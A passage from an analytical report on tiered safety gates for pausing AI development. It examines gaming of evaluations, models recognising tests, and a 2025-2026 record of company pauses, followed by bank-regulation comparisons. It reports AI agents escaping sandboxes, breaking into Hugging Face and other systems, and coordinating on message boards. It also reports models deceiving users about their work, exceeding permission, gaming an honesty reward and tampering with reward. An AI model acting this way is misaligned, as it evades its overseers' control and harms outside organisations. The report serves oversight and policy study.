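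Even as a group, those conversations scored no higher than 3 out of 5 in any category of harm when the team applied the scale's numerical definitions, and escalation on severity requires a 4. The same was true of a large number of sexualised fake images made with xAI's Grok. Both cases scored 3 in several categories, but the flowchart, like a worst-of rule, has no way to add the scores up. The team's results list both as escalated, yet an assessor who applied the numbers strictly might have stopped at an alert.

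Gomez and colleagues also found gaps in existing law. The European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 mostly require confirmed harm before a company must report an incident. In California, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. A gate that used this definition would not pause deployment until the theft had caused such harm. The laws also assess incidents one at a time, and some of their terms are hard to test, such as an infringement of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". For continuous harm, Gomez and colleagues propose a method from finance that raises an alarm when the rate of harm rises abnormally above a baseline.

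One discarded case was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Discarding it treats unconfirmed AI involvement as no involvement. The count of incidents can also be low because nobody was in a position to see them. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, note that some state influence campaigns produced no signal in any developer's systems and were discovered only through intelligence work and journalism.

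The study's ten cases can't establish an error rate. The team that designed the flowchart also applied it, so the study doesn't show how often independent assessors would agree. Vague wording probably reduces agreement. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that a threshold such as "meaningful uplift" lacks the numbers needed to enforce it consistently. The paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts, where participants also worried that incident records leave out developers' failures.

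### How accurate are AI forecasts?

Abaluck's proposed gate would depend on AI forecasts of disasters, so its reliability depends on how well AI models forecast. Researchers usually measure this with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

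Abaluck uses ForecastBench, a public set of forecasting questions, and finds that the best models of 2025 and 2026 forecast better than the best of 2024. The newer models are about as accurate as the median member of the public but less accurate than superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The comparison with people is indirect, because people answered only the questions from July 2024. Abaluck makes the comparison through two older models that answered some of the same later questions, on which one was consistently about 0.015 better than the other.

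None of this tests forecasts of catastrophes or access to a company's secrets, both of which the gate needs. Brier scores also reveal little about forecasts of rare events. Suppose one evaluator gives a disaster a 1 percent chance, another gives it 10 percent, and it doesn't happen. Their scores are 0.0001 and 0.01. The difference is smaller than the gap between the two older models' scores, yet only the second forecast would reach a 10 percent cut-point. Abaluck would therefore first check the evaluators on more frequent events, such as model release dates and minor security incidents. A good record on those would be encouraging, though it might not carry over to catastrophes.

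Human forecasters may not be a reliable standard here either. According to Hong and colleagues, subject experts and superforecasters predicted success rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it before the results of the biology trial were known. A biology rating based on that forecast would have been above a cut-point set at a doubling of the success rate, but the trial's estimate of the ratio between the rates with and without AI was below 1.

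### How a developer could lower a rating

A test score is informative because whatever makes a model more dangerous usually also raises the score. Once a release depends on the score, the developer has a reason to look for changes that lower it without reducing the danger, and these are often the easiest changes to make. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

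A team can honestly settle on a test that misses a danger. Suppose it tries five reasonable versions of a test on a dangerous model, and each version misses the danger half the time. If the errors are independent, the model will pass at least one version 97 percent of the time, and the team may sincerely conclude that this version was the best designed.

The most obvious way to game an indicator is to choose the test. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. There is no evidence that OpenAI manipulated the test, but it wanted a good result and wrote the test after learning what had gone wrong. Six days after publishing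 the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification about which of its alignment tests it had built after training. It also stated that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. Even a model with no failures in 100 attempts could have a true failure rate of about 3 percent.

It is harder for outsiders to check how much effort a developer put into a test. When GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at puzzle games, OpenAI looked into it and found two settings that were lowering its performance. On a hacking test, a low score lets deployment proceed, so a developer has much less reason to check whether the harness is lowering the score. It can also allow fewer attempts, spend less on computing or assign less skilled testers, and each of these choices can look like ordinary cost-saving.

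A developer can exploit timing by testing an early version and releasing a later one, or by starting a slow study so late that the results arrive after the launch. It has even more room to exploit definitions. One model's estimated horizon varied by a factor of at least 24 across METR's three treatments of cheating, so a company that chose among them after seeing the results would in effect be choosing its own tier. It could do this without changing the framework's text, unlike in the rewriting that Zhu documented.

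### Models that recognise a test

A model may also perform differently when it recognises a test, so a rating may not describe how it behaves in use. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study done with OpenAI, measured how often models mention in their written reasoning that someone is evaluating them. In one OpenAI training run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, the rate rose from 2.0 percent early on to 20.6 percent late in the run.

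The study also trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to break rules covertly. In o3, covert actions fell from 13 percent of tests to 0.4 percent, while mentions of being evaluated rose from 2.3 to 4.5 percent. Apollo Research cautions that awareness of the test may explain part of the improvement. On the ladder, such a model's alignment rating might fall from 2 to 0 without anyone knowing how much of the change came from better alignment and how much from awareness of the test.

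More recent figures vary widely. *SayDo* (2026), which tests models on hazardous tasks for robots, found signs of suspicion in 19 percent of the single-response tests that came with visible reasoning. The figure was 6 percent where the model controlled a robot step by step, and most of the cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) gave six openly available models a set of honesty tests, and at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. These studies used different models and tests, so their results don't extend or contradict the rise that Apollo Research measured.

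These figures count only the awareness that models write down. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), earlier research found that frontier models, when asked, can tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use with accuracy well above chance. Models may therefore be aware of being tested more often than these figures show.

It is less clear how much this distorts the results. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek's model acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it showed awareness and in 39 percent of the others. If awareness caused that whole difference and appeared in a fifth of episodes, the measured rate would be 36 percent instead of 39, which matters only if a cut-point lies in between. If it appeared in every episode, the rate would then be 24 percent, and a modest safety margin would no longer cover the error. But *SayDo* found no systematic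 influence on outcomes, and other research has found effects that differ in size and even direction between models.

Awareness also makes good results harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more concerned, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A gate should therefore require evidence about why visible misbehaviour has fallen before lowering a model's alignment rating.

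### Whether a worst-of rule is harder to game

Under a worst-of rule, a developer must suppress every indicator that would otherwise close the gate. Suppose a danger sets off all five indicators, and the developer has an independent 80 percent chance of suppressing each one. It would then pass the gate only 33 percent of the time (0.8^5). It also can't offset a bad score with good ones, as it could if the scores were averaged.

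This protection disappears when a danger shows up on only one indicator. In the original example, with ratings of 2, 1, 1, 0 and 1, the developer can move from restricted access to general release by lowering the cyber rating from 2 to 1, which would lower the average only from 1 to 0.8. Under a worst-of rule, the developer knows exactly which rating to lower, and a small change in it can move the model a whole tier. Some methods of gaming also lower several ratings at once. A weak harness can reduce the scores on every capability test, and a model that recognises when it is being tested may do so on every test.

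Adding indicators also gives developers more grounds to ask for weaker cut-points, because they can fairly complain that false alarms add up. As the earlier arithmetic showed, holding the total false-alarm rate to 5 percent with five indicators limits each to about 1 percent. On the same bell-curve assumptions as before, a hacking test that caught a faint danger half the time would then catch it only a quarter of the time. A company that wanted a weaker hacking test could therefore get one by making an honest argument about false alarms.

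A long list of indicators protects against gaming mainly when several of them can detect the same danger by different means. For hacking, these could be an outside test, records of how customers use the model and a count of real incidents. A developer would struggle to influence all three with one decision.

### Outside testers, hidden tests and margins

Outside testers don't share the developer's interest in opening the gate, but they usually depend on the developer for access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model, a version described as "railfree", and access to its unedited reasoning. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR didn't change its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions that relied on private information. METR says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation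 as formal oversight. A gate would need testers with a right to publish their rating, even if technical details stayed secret.

Testing only the finished model may also be too late. METR argues that a traditional pre-release test can't establish whether training has merely taught a model to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems. In July 2026, Apollo Research called for outside assessments of training runs to become standard.

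Keeping test questions hidden and writing new ones both make it harder for a developer to train a model on the test. Testers also need harder questions once a model reaches a test's maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench. Hidden questions can still leak, since a test that runs through a developer's own servers can leave a copy there. The model may also find the answers during the test. In some of its cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reveal METR's hidden tests. Outside testers should therefore replace questions regularly and check the transcripts before they accept a score.

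Testers can limit the freedom to choose definitions by fixing the method in advance and publishing every run, including those they don't use. Some changes will still be necessary, and the biology trial shows a good way to make them. After the laboratory work ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original level, because the original hadn't allowed for limits in the experiment. They did this before anyone analysing the data knew which participants had used AI. A gate could likewise let people change a cut-point only if they haven't seen the scores of any system awaiting a decision.

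A safety margin sets the cut-point below the dangerous level to allow for some of the remaining error. Its size could be based on measured gaps between testing methods. The two settings that OpenAI changed nearly tripled its model's score, so a rule that relied on the weaker harness could set its cut-point at about a third of the dangerous score. METR's highest time-horizon figure is at least 24 times its lowest. Dividing a two-month limit of about 350 working hours by 24 gives less than 15 hours, not far above the strictest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. With a margin that large, the gate would stop many models far short of a two-month horizon, and the developer would have a strong case for weakening it. Better tests would allow a smaller margin, so developers who object to a wide one have a reason to fund them.

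## What AI companies did when warning signs appeared, 2025 to 2026

Between May 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic added safeguards, restricted a model or stopped work on safety grounds at least twelve times. Neither company was following a full tiered rule, but these cases show what triggers a stop in practice and what ends it. Most of the details come from the companies themselves.

| Date | What the company saw | Written threshold beforehand? | Action | Duration | Exit condition |
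|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 might significantly help people make biological weapons | Yes | Released it with ASL-3 safeguards | Open-ended | None needed |
| August 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-5 might reach High in biology | Yes | Released it with extra safeguards | Open-ended | None needed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: Mythos Preview was learning to cheat in training | None known | Undid three days of training | Brief | Changes to the training tasks |
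| April 2026 | Anthropic: flawed training tasks were outpacing review | None known | Froze changes to them | About a month | Fresh certification of each repaired task |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: Mythos was a powerful hacker | No | Withheld it from the public and moved staff to security | Most staff back by early summer | Unpublished criteria for each team |
| By July 2026 | OpenAI: a long-running model got round its restrictions | None known | Paused internal use | Not stated | Tests of new safeguards on past failures |
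| July 2026 | OpenAI: its agents broke into Hugging Face | None known | Paused some training and held back the largest run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | General aims, published during the hold |
| August 2026 | OpenAI: Astra might be Critical in cyber | Yes | Paused Astra work that lacked stronger controls | 25 days until OpenAI judged release acceptable | Adequate safeguards |
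| July and August 2026 | Anthropic: its models had entered real systems during tests | None known | Paused cyber evaluations and riskier training tasks | Several weeks, longer for some tasks | New isolation, monitoring and review |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI: an agent in training reached the internet | None known for a pause this wide | Paused training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A validated fix and further attack tests |
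| 28 September 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor | None known | Cancelled its release | Permanent for that version | None |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic: no particular incident | None known | Delayed training its next model and paused general release of new frontier models | At least six weeks for training | Leaders' satisfaction with progress on safety |

Written thresholds triggered three of the twelve actions, incidents triggered four, and managers' judgement triggered five. In 2026, thresholds triggered one of the ten actions. These categories are rough because cheating during training could also count as an incident.

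The two actions in 2025 worked much as Karnofsky's if-then commitments were meant to. Both companies treated their biological thresholds as crossed without waiting for proof. OpenAI had begun preparing in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites that preparation as the precedent for the company's handling of Astra. Both companies had safeguards ready by the time their models were ready, so neither had to stop anything.

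Most of the trouble in 2026 came from model behavior, which the companies' thresholds mostly didn't cover because they focused on capabilities. OpenAI's framework had no level for an agent that leaves its test environment, and Anthropic had dropped its cyber category in February.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran copies of them as agents, which use software tools to work through a task, inside sandboxes (computing environments closed off from other systems). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline of what followed.

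On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents on a server that OpenAI used to distribute software packages. By 26 May, an agent had used the same server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both kinds of activity in late May. But the leaders who dealt with the next stage of the problem didn't know that the agents had a message board or understand what their communication meant.

The agents obtained administrator access to the server on 26 June and overloaded it on 4 July. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, closed one known route, rebuilt the server and let cyber evaluations resume. On 8 July, the day OpenAI finished the rebuild, agents had internet access again and a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July and then took credentials from its systems. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging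 Face a day later.

OpenAI therefore had two chances to stop before the break-in. In late May it had the information, but the information hadn't reached anyone who would act on it. In July it did act, but it treated the problem as a server fault and restarted after the repair, without requiring anyone to show that agents could no longer escape.

The evaluations that led to the intrusion were meant to show how dangerous the models were. OpenAI had deliberately run them with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't solve a task honestly looked for the answer elsewhere.

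This is a problem for any gate based on capability tests, because the models that most need testing are also the most dangerous to test. A developer that suspends its evaluations after an incident also stops getting new cyber ratings. A rule could let a rating expire if nobody can renew it safely, and apply the higher rating until someone can. The rule should also set safety requirements for the tests. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that each task is solvable before they run it.

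OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so it was partly testing them on a case it had adjusted them to catch.

### The summer pause and Astra's Critical rating

Straight after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this pause on 18 August, after it had ended, and stated that the largest planned run was still on hold.

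Explanations for the pause vary. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had paused after the intrusion to strengthen its training systems. In August, according to Fortune (2026), it had told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Fortune also pointed to the framework's commitment to stop at Critical. According to the journalist Alex Heath, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Sam Altman said training had slowed because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

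The intrusion is the more likely original cause of the pause. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the pause began in late July. OpenAI didn't conclude until 6 August that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, so the threshold can't have started the pause, though it may have affected what happened next.

On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. Other Astra work continued. By 18 August, some training and evaluation met the new standard, but a significant number of jobs were still waiting.

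On 1 September, OpenAI upgraded the finding to a definite Critical. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. OpenAI concluded in the same announcement that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra was therefore never officially Critical without safeguards OpenAI considered adequate, and the full halt the framework requires at that level never clearly took effect. Acting on "cannot rule out" was the cautious choice, and it gave the company 25 days to prepare. It also left OpenAI to decide both when Astra officially became Critical and whether its safeguards were sufficient by then.

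OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available but to limit its advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, then give more defenders access later. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber help in a test, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in eight tries. Other filters and account checks should lower those odds, but OpenAI had not published beforehand any figure that the safeguards had to reach.

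On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment from smaller runs before ending the hold on the largest training run. That was an exit condition, but it didn't specify how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it. The hold ended on 28 August. When OpenAI announced the restart, it cited new safety and security requirements but gave no results from the smaller runs. Another agent escaped 23 days after the restart.

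### Eleven days in September

The agent that escaped on 20 September was being trained on an information-search task and was not allowed to use the internet. It found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. The escape did far less damage than the Hugging Face intrusion, but it came after OpenAI had announced stronger controls against this kind of escape.

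The episode is also the closest on record to a test of a pre-committed action. Under the monitoring rules that OpenAI published in August, the most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 20 September, the monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the chatbot, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the run continued for about two and a half hours.

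If this alert belonged in the top category, staff stopped the run more than an hour and a half late, but it may not have belonged there. OpenAI found that its monitor had underrated the severity of some similar escapes. In some cases, reviewers had also seen that an agent hadn't found the information it was looking for and assumed that it had failed to get out. A fixed deadline does little good if the people or software applying it can misclassify the event.

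OpenAI's wider response was stricter than in July. It stopped training its most capable models and using them internally, and it published an exit condition during the pause. According to Kahn, work would stay paused until OpenAI had "validated that the gap is resolved" and carried out more red-teaming (deliberate attacks on its own defences). Of the exit conditions in these twelve cases, this was the easiest for an outsider to check.

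OpenAI ended its training pause on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's account of the red-teaming, in which teams of agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and tightened its network before resuming, but it did not return the model from the September incident to training.

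The red-teaming probably made the systems safer, since it found flaws that would otherwise have remained. But the exit condition only required OpenAI to carry out the attacks, not to achieve a particular result. OpenAI reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but harder routes may exist.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced on 23 October that training had restarted 22 days earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had repaired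 every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. An exit condition that required outside confirmation of the repairs would have kept training paused until someone verified them.

### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't among the models that OpenAI paused in September, and no escape led to OpenAI's decision about it. The newsletter thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

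OpenAI cancelled the release but hoped to train later GPT-6 models from the same base. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have served users well. That may well be true, which is partly why the case is hard to classify. A company has commercial reasons to withhold a model that misleads its customers, so doing so is weak evidence that it would withhold one that customers liked but that endangered other people.

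No category in OpenAI's 2025 framework covers deception or exceeding permission, so the framework alone would not have stopped the model. OpenAI has since outlined how it might make a safety case before training a frontier model. The outline includes written dissents, the ability to pause or undo training, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Naming who decides would fill one of the gaps the audits found, although all three work for the company. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, so it hasn't yet committed to making one.

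### Anthropic's stops

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, then paused or restricted work repeatedly over the rest of the year. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several of these decisions. In February, staff noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and piling up caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training and resumed from a version that hadn't learned these habits.

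By spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. It had also accidentally trained some models on their private reasoning, which risks teaching them to hide that reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its production training tasks for about a month and required staff to re-certify every task they repaired. It flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use.

Anthropic later tested what such flaws can do by training a model on 80 tasks that models could cheat on. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved as much. The experiment gives some support to the freeze because it shows that the kind of flaws Anthropic was removing can cause serious misbehaviour. It doesn't show how much misbehaviour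 the freeze prevented, because the flaws were more concentrated in the test model's training.

Also in April, Anthropic decided not to release Mythos to the public because of its hacking ability, as Gizmodo reported. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set "strict exit criteria" that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. Those criteria were fixed in advance, which is rare among these cases, but Anthropic didn't publish them.

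None of this prevented the incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, in which Claude models entered three organisations' systems during external cyber evaluations. Someone had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations and, briefly, internal ones. It also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks, and some were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor at the end of August. External evaluations resumed once testers had agreed to new practices, including checking before each run that the sandbox is closed.

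Anthropic concedes that its audits before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. Its monitoring also missed the danger because it mostly covered uses of its models other than evaluations, and automated reviews checked only a sample of evaluation records after the fact. Anthropic went back through its past evaluations in July because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion.

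Human reviewers had also, in some cases, dismissed warnings about training tasks as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in use. OpenAI's reviewers made a similar mistake in September. A worst-of rule produces more false alarms, so it could also lead to missed dangers if reviewers see so many that they stop believing real warnings.

At the end of November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed that no incident had prompted the decision and said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He did not say what progress would be satisfactory. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses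 a new model for AI research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The 14-day wait is a clear rule that requires no test and leaves little to argue about. But it ends once the time has passed, whatever the model's risk, so it delays a harmless model as long as a dangerous one. It is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei himself recommends, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the gap to commercial pressure.

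### Warnings that led to no announcement

The record mostly shows occasions when a company decided to act. The twelve actions by OpenAI and Anthropic would be a good response to 15 warnings serious enough to justify action, but a poor response to 60. Nobody outside the companies knows how many such warnings there were, and the companies may not know either.

Several cases became public only because outsiders reported or asked about them. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Google did not disclose until 18 September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during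 a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

The research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, also reports undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico. It is unclear whether the September attempt was part of the escape OpenAI had reported or separate from it.

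Even a company that intends to report everything may learn of an incident late. An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian medical services portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. During the first eight weeks, an honest assessor would have left the incident out of the rating because OpenAI had not yet discovered it.

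The cases also can't show how often companies pause without good cause, because no company has reported a pause it later judged unnecessary. Such pauses may be rare, or companies may prefer to describe every pause as worthwhile.

### Whether a worst-of gate would have acted sooner

The hypothetical ladder introduced earlier can be applied to these events, assuming that a 3 on any indicator pauses release, internal use and training together. The result depends largely on what counts as a 3 for security and incidents. The original example used a narrow definition, a break-in at another organisation, but a wider one could include any case where an agent reaches the internet without permission.

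| Case | Indicator that decides | Timing compared with the company's own action |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Security and incidents | About eight weeks sooner with the wide cut-point; no sooner with the narrow one |
| Astra | Cyber capability | The same time if "cannot rule out" earns a 3; 25 days later if the rule requires proof |
| Anthropic's test incidents | Security and incidents | About the same time, once staff had found them |
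| Escape on 20 September | Security and incidents | The same day with the wide cut-point; not at all with the narrow one |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests | Possibly not at all |
| Anthropic's November delay | None | Not at all |

A gate could have helped most in the Hugging Face case. With the wide cut-point, the agents' internet access in late May would have closed it more than six weeks before the break-in. But the rule would have had to cover training and internal tests, because the model mainly responsible was never meant for release. The staff who saw the warning would also have had to report it to whoever set the rating, because a formula that takes the highest rating can't include one that nobody submitted. OpenAI failed to pass on information in May, so a duty to report such events within a day, with the right to trigger a temporary stop, would have mattered more than whether the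 formula used the highest rating or the average.

A gate that closed in May would still have reopened too early if its exit condition had been a repair, because OpenAI's July repair lasted less than a day. Requiring red-team agents to try and fail to escape first would have been much more likely to reveal the remaining escape routes, judging by how many the September exercise found.

If a sandbox fails for one model, the rule should also raise the security rating of every model that relies on similar protection. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier model that spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox so that it could post a result publicly. OpenAI paused internal use of that model, built new tests from its failures, and restored limited access under closer monitoring. Other models were working in sandboxes at the time of the escape.

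OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, so under the wide cut-point a company with similar containment could expect repeated pauses until it improved. Few of these pauses would be false alarms in the sense used earlier, since the agents really had escaped, but many of the escapes did little harm. A graded response might stop the affected run at once and pause everything only if the escape turns out to affect other models.

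The gate would have closed on time for Astra, but its conditions for reopening would have been stricter than OpenAI's. Once safeguards lowered the cyber rating from 3 to 2, the ladder would have allowed only restricted access, so people who wanted the model for accounting or translation would have had to wait because of its hacking ability. OpenAI restricted the dangerous ability and released the rest. This is a sensible refinement if the safeguards hold. The overall level could determine how strict the response must be, and the indicator that set the level could determine which uses to restrict.

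A worst-of gate can also miss a model that is worse than its predecessor, as GPT-6.1 Astra was, because the gate compares each model only with a fixed cut-point. For example, if deception rose from 3 to 6 percent of tests and the cut-point for a higher rating was 10 percent, the rating would not change. Raising the rating whenever a model is clearly worse than the last one released would catch this, but noisy tests would cause some extra false alarms.

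Anthropic's November delay would not have happened under the ladder, because no indicator had moved. The same is probably true of its freeze on training tasks in April, which began because reviewers couldn't keep up. Unless companies are also free to stop for unlisted reasons, a company could cite low ratings to justify carrying on when its own staff wanted to stop.

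## Tiered gates in banking, nuclear power, public health and stock markets

The twelve actions by OpenAI and Anthropic are too few and too recent to show how a tiered rule performs over many years. Regulators in other fields have more experience. US law has tied the treatment of weak banks to fixed thresholds since 1991, and the US nuclear regulator has rated reactors by colour since 2000. California used a tiered rule for COVID-19 restrictions for nine and a half months, and China's stock markets used one for four trading days.

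### US banks: most failures flagged, but too late

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold its assets and paid its debts. Losses come out of capital first, and once capital is gone, they fall on the fund that insures depositors. Critics blamed regulators for reacting too slowly to the bank failures of the 1980s, and in 1991 Congress created a procedure called prompt corrective action. It places each bank in one of five categories based on its capital and requires harsher treatment as capital falls.

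The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, applies a worst-of rule: a bank counts as undercapitalised if it falls short on "any relevant capital measure". *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the thresholds that applied during the 2008 financial crisis. Two of the three capital ratios compare capital with assets weighted by risk, and the other uses total assets. Core capital is mostly shareholders' equity, while total capital adds weaker forms, such as some kinds of debt.

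| Category | Total capital, risk-weighted | Core capital, risk-weighted | Core capital, unweighted | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | Ordinary supervision |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Possible limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 4% | Under 4% | A recovery plan and limits on growth |
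| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 3% | Under 3% | At least one stronger step, such as a forced share sale or new managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Not used | Not used | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Closure, generally within 90 days |

In GAO's example, a fast-growing bank has ratios of 9, 6 and 3.5 percent, which separately would place it in the second, first and third categories. It goes into the third, the lowest of these. The law also generally gives an undercapitalised bank 45 days to submit its plan, and the regulator about 60 days to rule on it. Any company that controls the bank must guarantee the plan until the bank has been adequately capitalised for four quarters in a row.

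Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the bottom three categories. Of these, 270 failed, 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and 30 had recovered. Only 25 banks failed without triggering the rule first, so the gate was triggered before 92 percent of failures, with few clearly false alarms.

But the rule was meant to deal with weak banks before they cost the fund money, and all 270 caused a loss. The median loss was 27.7 percent of assets, compared with 29.1 percent for banks that failed without triggering the rule. After allowing for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the rule reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less. A gate should therefore be judged on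 how much time it leaves to act, as well as on false alarms and missed dangers.

Officials at the agency that runs the insurance fund told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the cut-points. The 569 banks don't include any that stayed healthy for this reason, so these figures omit that benefit. But the rule may also discourage people from investing in a struggling bank, because they would lose their money if the regulator closed it.

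### Early warnings that nobody had to act on

The rule was late because capital is a lagging indicator: it worsens only after the underlying problem has developed. At the end of 2006, bad loans made up 1.07 percent of assets at banks that later failed and 0.58 percent at comparable healthy banks. By early 2008, the figures were 4.54 and 1.25 percent. At that point, a GAO model that combined several such measures estimated a 20 percent chance of failure within a year for banks that later failed without triggering the rule, compared with about 3 percent for healthy banks.

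Bank examiners also had early warnings. They rate six aspects of a bank, including its management and its access to cash, from 1 (best) to 5, then use their judgement to set an overall rating. Among 292 failed banks, 76 percent had received a 3 on at least one aspect, typically more than a year before failure. But in 65 percent of cases the overall rating skipped 3, often going from 2 to 4 in a single quarter. Acting on the worst of the six ratings would have given regulators more time at many of these banks, though it would presumably have flagged some healthy banks too.

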